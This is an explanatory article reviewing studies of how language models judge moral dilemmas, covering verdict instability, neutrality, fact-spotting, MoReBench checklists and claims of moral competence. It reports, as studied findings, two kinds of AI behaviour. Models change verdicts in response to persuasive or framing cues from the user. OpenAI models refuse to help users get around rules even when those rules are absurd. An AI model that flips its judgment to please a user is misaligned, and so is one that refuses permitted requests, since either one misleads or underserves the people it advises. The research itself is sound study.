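In the contested set, seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, clearly favored one answer over the other. The average entropy of their answers was equivalent to an 80/20 split. GPT-4, both versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 tended to agree with one another, and all four strongly favored refusing the dying mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models similar leanings. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that their answers were right, because they did not reach them independently.

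The prompts also told models not to say they were unable to answer moral questions. The results therefore show which way the models leaned when pressed to answer. Without that instruction, a user of the same chatbots might have received no verdict.

### The same conflict told differently

In 2022, ChatGPT argued both sides of the trolley problem. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often newer models change their verdicts on everyday conflicts. They used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

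The researchers then had another model alter the posts while keeping the underlying conflict the same. In a separate test, they left the posts unchanged and changed the format of the request.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A new point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
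| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

A persuasive cue can be evidence, since learning that the other person has "done this kind of thing before" might reasonably affect who seems to be at fault. A changed verdict is more troubling when the edit only mentions the weather, which should make no difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% rate of change for trivial edits as noise, because the models gave differing verdicts across three identical runs on 8.3% of posts. But the two figures aren't comparable. If a model gives its usual verdict nine times in ten, a single new run will differ from that verdict 10% of the time, while three runs will disagree 27% of the time. The comparable noise level is therefore below 8.3%, and even trivial edits probably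 changed some verdicts.

One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her very anxious. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four answered that he was at fault.

Verdicts changed most often in borderline cases like this one. They changed more often on posts where a model had already given varied answers to identical prompts, and verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault changed more often than verdicts that blamed the other party. The exact rates are unreliable because the paper gives both 54.0% and 30.2% for verdicts that no one was at fault. The set of rates that includes 54.0% is also too high to average to the overall rate of 12.4% for altered posts.

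"Borderline" here means that the models were unsure, not that people were divided. The two probably overlap, and the researchers could check by comparing the unstable posts with the forum's votes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the request matters more than how the story is told. But they measured the effect of format on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and verdicts of that kind were fairly stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of borderline cases than the full set, which would make format look more important than it is.

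Giving models the story without instructions is closest to how people use chatbots, and it had the largest effect. Models blamed the narrator in 9% of these free-form replies, compared with 38% when they had to give a verdict first. Another model sorted the replies into categories. Two people who sorted them by hand agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% is probably sorting error. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fourfold drop in blame is more reliable.

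Models designed to reason at length before answering still had the same problem. In a similar test of four of them, including DeepSeek R1, 19.4% of verdicts changed.

Point of view also affected how sure the models sounded. They used more words like "clearly" and fewer like "perhaps" when explaining their answers to third-person stories. But the difference was about one word in every 1,200, and each explanation was a single paragraph, so few readers would have noticed it.

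### Staying neutral where people disagree

A model can avoid changing sides on a contested question by declining to take a side. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* to test whether models do this. Its moral questions include 43 dilemmas known to be contested because no more than 70% of 25 people had chosen the same answer to each.

Five models each answered moral questions and judged arguments about them. When answering, they could say yes, say no or call the question debatable. When judging, they compared an argument for yes with an argument for no, or scored the two separately. They also judged debates between two copies of themselves. The table shows how often each model was neutral on the 43 dilemmas, which for a judge means declaring a tie or giving equal scores.

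| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring them separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |

Every model was less neutral when comparing two arguments than when answering the question. Radharapu and colleagues warn that the balanced answers may be only a "facade of neutrality". Developers use models as judges to train other models, so a judge that regularly favours one side of a contested question could pass that preference on to them.

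However, the judges were prompted to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, not which side was morally right. A judge could think a dilemma has no clear answer and still find one argument better written. Equal scores are ambiguous too, since a judge might give 8 out of 10 to any competent argument.

How often GPT-4o gave a neutral answer depended on the prompt's format. It was neutral on 84% of the dilemmas when the prompt offered that option, but on only 30% when it received just the question. On 100 evenly split posts from the same Reddit forum, the rate fell from 73% to 21%. Someone who types a contested moral question into a chatbot is therefore more likely to get a verdict than the table suggests.

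It is also debatable whether a model should be neutral. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand on a contested question. For a reader who thinks there is a correct answer about assisted death, "debatable" accurately describes public opinion but doesn't answer the question.

### Noticing which facts matter

Test questions usually contain little besides the morally important facts, but a person describing a real problem might include a lot of irrelevant detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether such detail affects how well models answer in *Discerning What Matters*.

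In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public analysed 12 short scenarios from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant facts, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being told who had written them.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, written in less morally loaded language and with the important facts placed among irrelevant ones. It also added responses from professional philosophers, and 586 new people rated the responses.

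The researchers analysed the ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a score β, with the public's score set at 0. The chance that a rater prefers a source's response to the public's is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant facts, which means that raters would prefer its response 58% of the time. The table converts the other significant scores the same way.

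| Source | Preferred to the public, published scenarios | Preferred to the public, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

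No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse at identifying relevant facts, and two of these also did worse at weighting them. The responses did not differ significantly in how well they gave reasons or reached conclusions.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral competence because the test writers have already picked out the relevant facts. The experiments can't show that this difference caused the reversal, because the second experiment also used different scenarios, raters and human respondents. Models may also have seen the published scenarios in training. A cleaner test would use the same scenarios with and without irrelevant detail.

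The "public" answers were better than a typical person's, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each scenario. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive, and means their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them.

The philosophers' result raises doubts about the ratings. Either moral philosophers are no better than other people at analysing these scenarios, or the raters couldn't recognise better analysis. Raters in the first experiment agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict. On average, 72% chose the more popular response in a pair, while random choices would produce about 61% with around a dozen raters per pair.

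### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) replaces raters' overall impressions with checklists. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's checklist. The criteria include whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them logically and avoids harmful recommendations. This grading doesn't assume that any particular verdict is correct.

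Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A response that meets criteria worth +3 and +2 but has a fault worth −2 scores 3 points.

In one scenario, students rely so much on an AI chess tutor that they are not learning to think for themselves, but giving them less help could hurt them in an important tournament. One criterion is roughly whether the response weighs these two concerns against each other. GPT-5-mini's response did: it acknowledged the trade-off and suggested that the tutor adapt how much it helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response mentioned the harm to learning but moved on to a general goal of improving learning for everyone.

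Models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harm but fewer than half of those about logical reasoning. The best models score about 60% to 70% overall in the most recent results available, from 2026.

These scores depend on another model, which judges whether a response meets each criterion. *MoReBench* (2025) chose this judge by comparing candidate models with a human expert on 7,176 decisions. The chosen model scored 76% on a measure that penalises both missed criteria and undeserved credit. That is reasonable agreement, but the judge could still make many mistakes on individual criteria.

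The benchmark also mainly scores the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which users may never see in full. A model could weigh a trade-off carefully in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer, or give a balanced answer after reasoning that looks careless. Handoko and colleagues note that larger models don't consistently beat medium-sized ones, perhaps because the larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. MoReBench scores are therefore an imperfect standard for judging readers' confidence in the answers they read.

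### Whether models reason better than most people

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Readers had already rated GPT-4o's advice above a professional ethicist's, but Lazar thinks style and length can sway such ratings, so he relies more on two recent projects by his research group.

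A larger follow-up to *Discerning What Matters*, which shares an author with it, generated 1,000 cases and tested models on each case with and without distracting material, a comparison the earlier study lacked. The models listed largely the same morally relevant facts both times, which suggests that irrelevant detail no longer misleads the best models.

Matching lists show that a model is hard to distract, but not that it picked the right facts. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it. He also writes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at this task. He describes the comparison with philosophers from Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, but in that experiment no model was significantly better than the public at identifying relevant facts, and the philosophers did about as well as the public.

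The second project re-examined MoReBench. Nobody knows how well people would do on it, because the experts wrote checklists while the models wrote analyses. A score of 65% might be poor, or it might be better than most philosophers would manage. When Lazar's team gave models the experts' instructions for writing checklists, scores under MoReBench's method rose as high as 89%. Models' original scores also rose when the team removed ambiguities from the experts' criteria.

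The original scores therefore probably understated the models' ability. But the resulting paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), limits its claim to structured dilemmas and explicit moral analysis. It also calls for tests that give people and models the same task. Such tests are needed to show that models reason better than most people.

Lazar describes two remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's models refused to help users get around rules at nearly the same high rate whether the rules were justified or absurd, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better. Models' preferences are also sometimes inconsistent. If a model sometimes chooses saving ten people over some other good outcome, it should choose saving a hundred over that outcome at least as often. On a test of this kind of consistency, the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

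Whether these findings show moral competence depends partly on the standard used. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence, found that 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of online workers. Only 41% tested consistency, and 15% tested whether verdicts were reasonable. Just three examined whether a model could recognize when it needed more information, as a good adviser often does.

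The review argues that most complex moral questions have no usable reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. It proposes judging models by whether their verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether they give good reasons and treat similar cases alike, and whether their mistakes are understandable. Lazar and Kilov worked on both this review and *Discerning What Matters*, so the doubts about existing tests and much of the case for models' competence come from the same small group.

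### What each standard can establish

Consistency is the only one of these standards that can reveal errors without anyone deciding which answers are right. Suppose every Reddit post has one correct verdict, and telling the story from another point of view doesn't change it. Then whenever the two versions get different verdicts, at least one is wrong. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, this happened 24.3% of the time, so at least 12% of all the verdicts were wrong. A reader who was 95% sure of each verdict would be overconfident by at least 7 points.

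This reasoning applies to both clear and contested questions, though the minimum error rate would be higher for borderline posts. The reasoning fails if a new point of view changes something morally important, which the researchers admit is possible, or if two verdicts can be equally acceptable. A model can also be consistent and wrong, as it would be if it always approved of robbing banks.

Agreement with the majority is a good measure of models' answers to clear moral questions. It identified the models whose answers favoured cheating in a marathon, and few people would dispute that those answers were wrong. On a contested question, it shows only which side a model's answer supports, or whether the answer describes public opinion accurately.

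One problem that Snoswell and colleagues raise with combining people's judgments is that a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three people consider whether to help a dying friend. They agree that helping is permissible if the friend's choice is truly free and a free choice is enough to justify helping.

| Person | Is the choice free? | Would a free choice be enough? | Is helping permissible? |
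|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. A model that gave the majority answer to all three questions would therefore contradict itself.

Expert checklists suit contested questions better, because they can give credit for good reasoning on either side. They still reflect the views of the experts who wrote them about which considerations matter, and MoReBench's experts came mostly from Western countries. Checklists also can't show which conclusion is right, since careful answers for and against helping the dying friend could earn the same high score.
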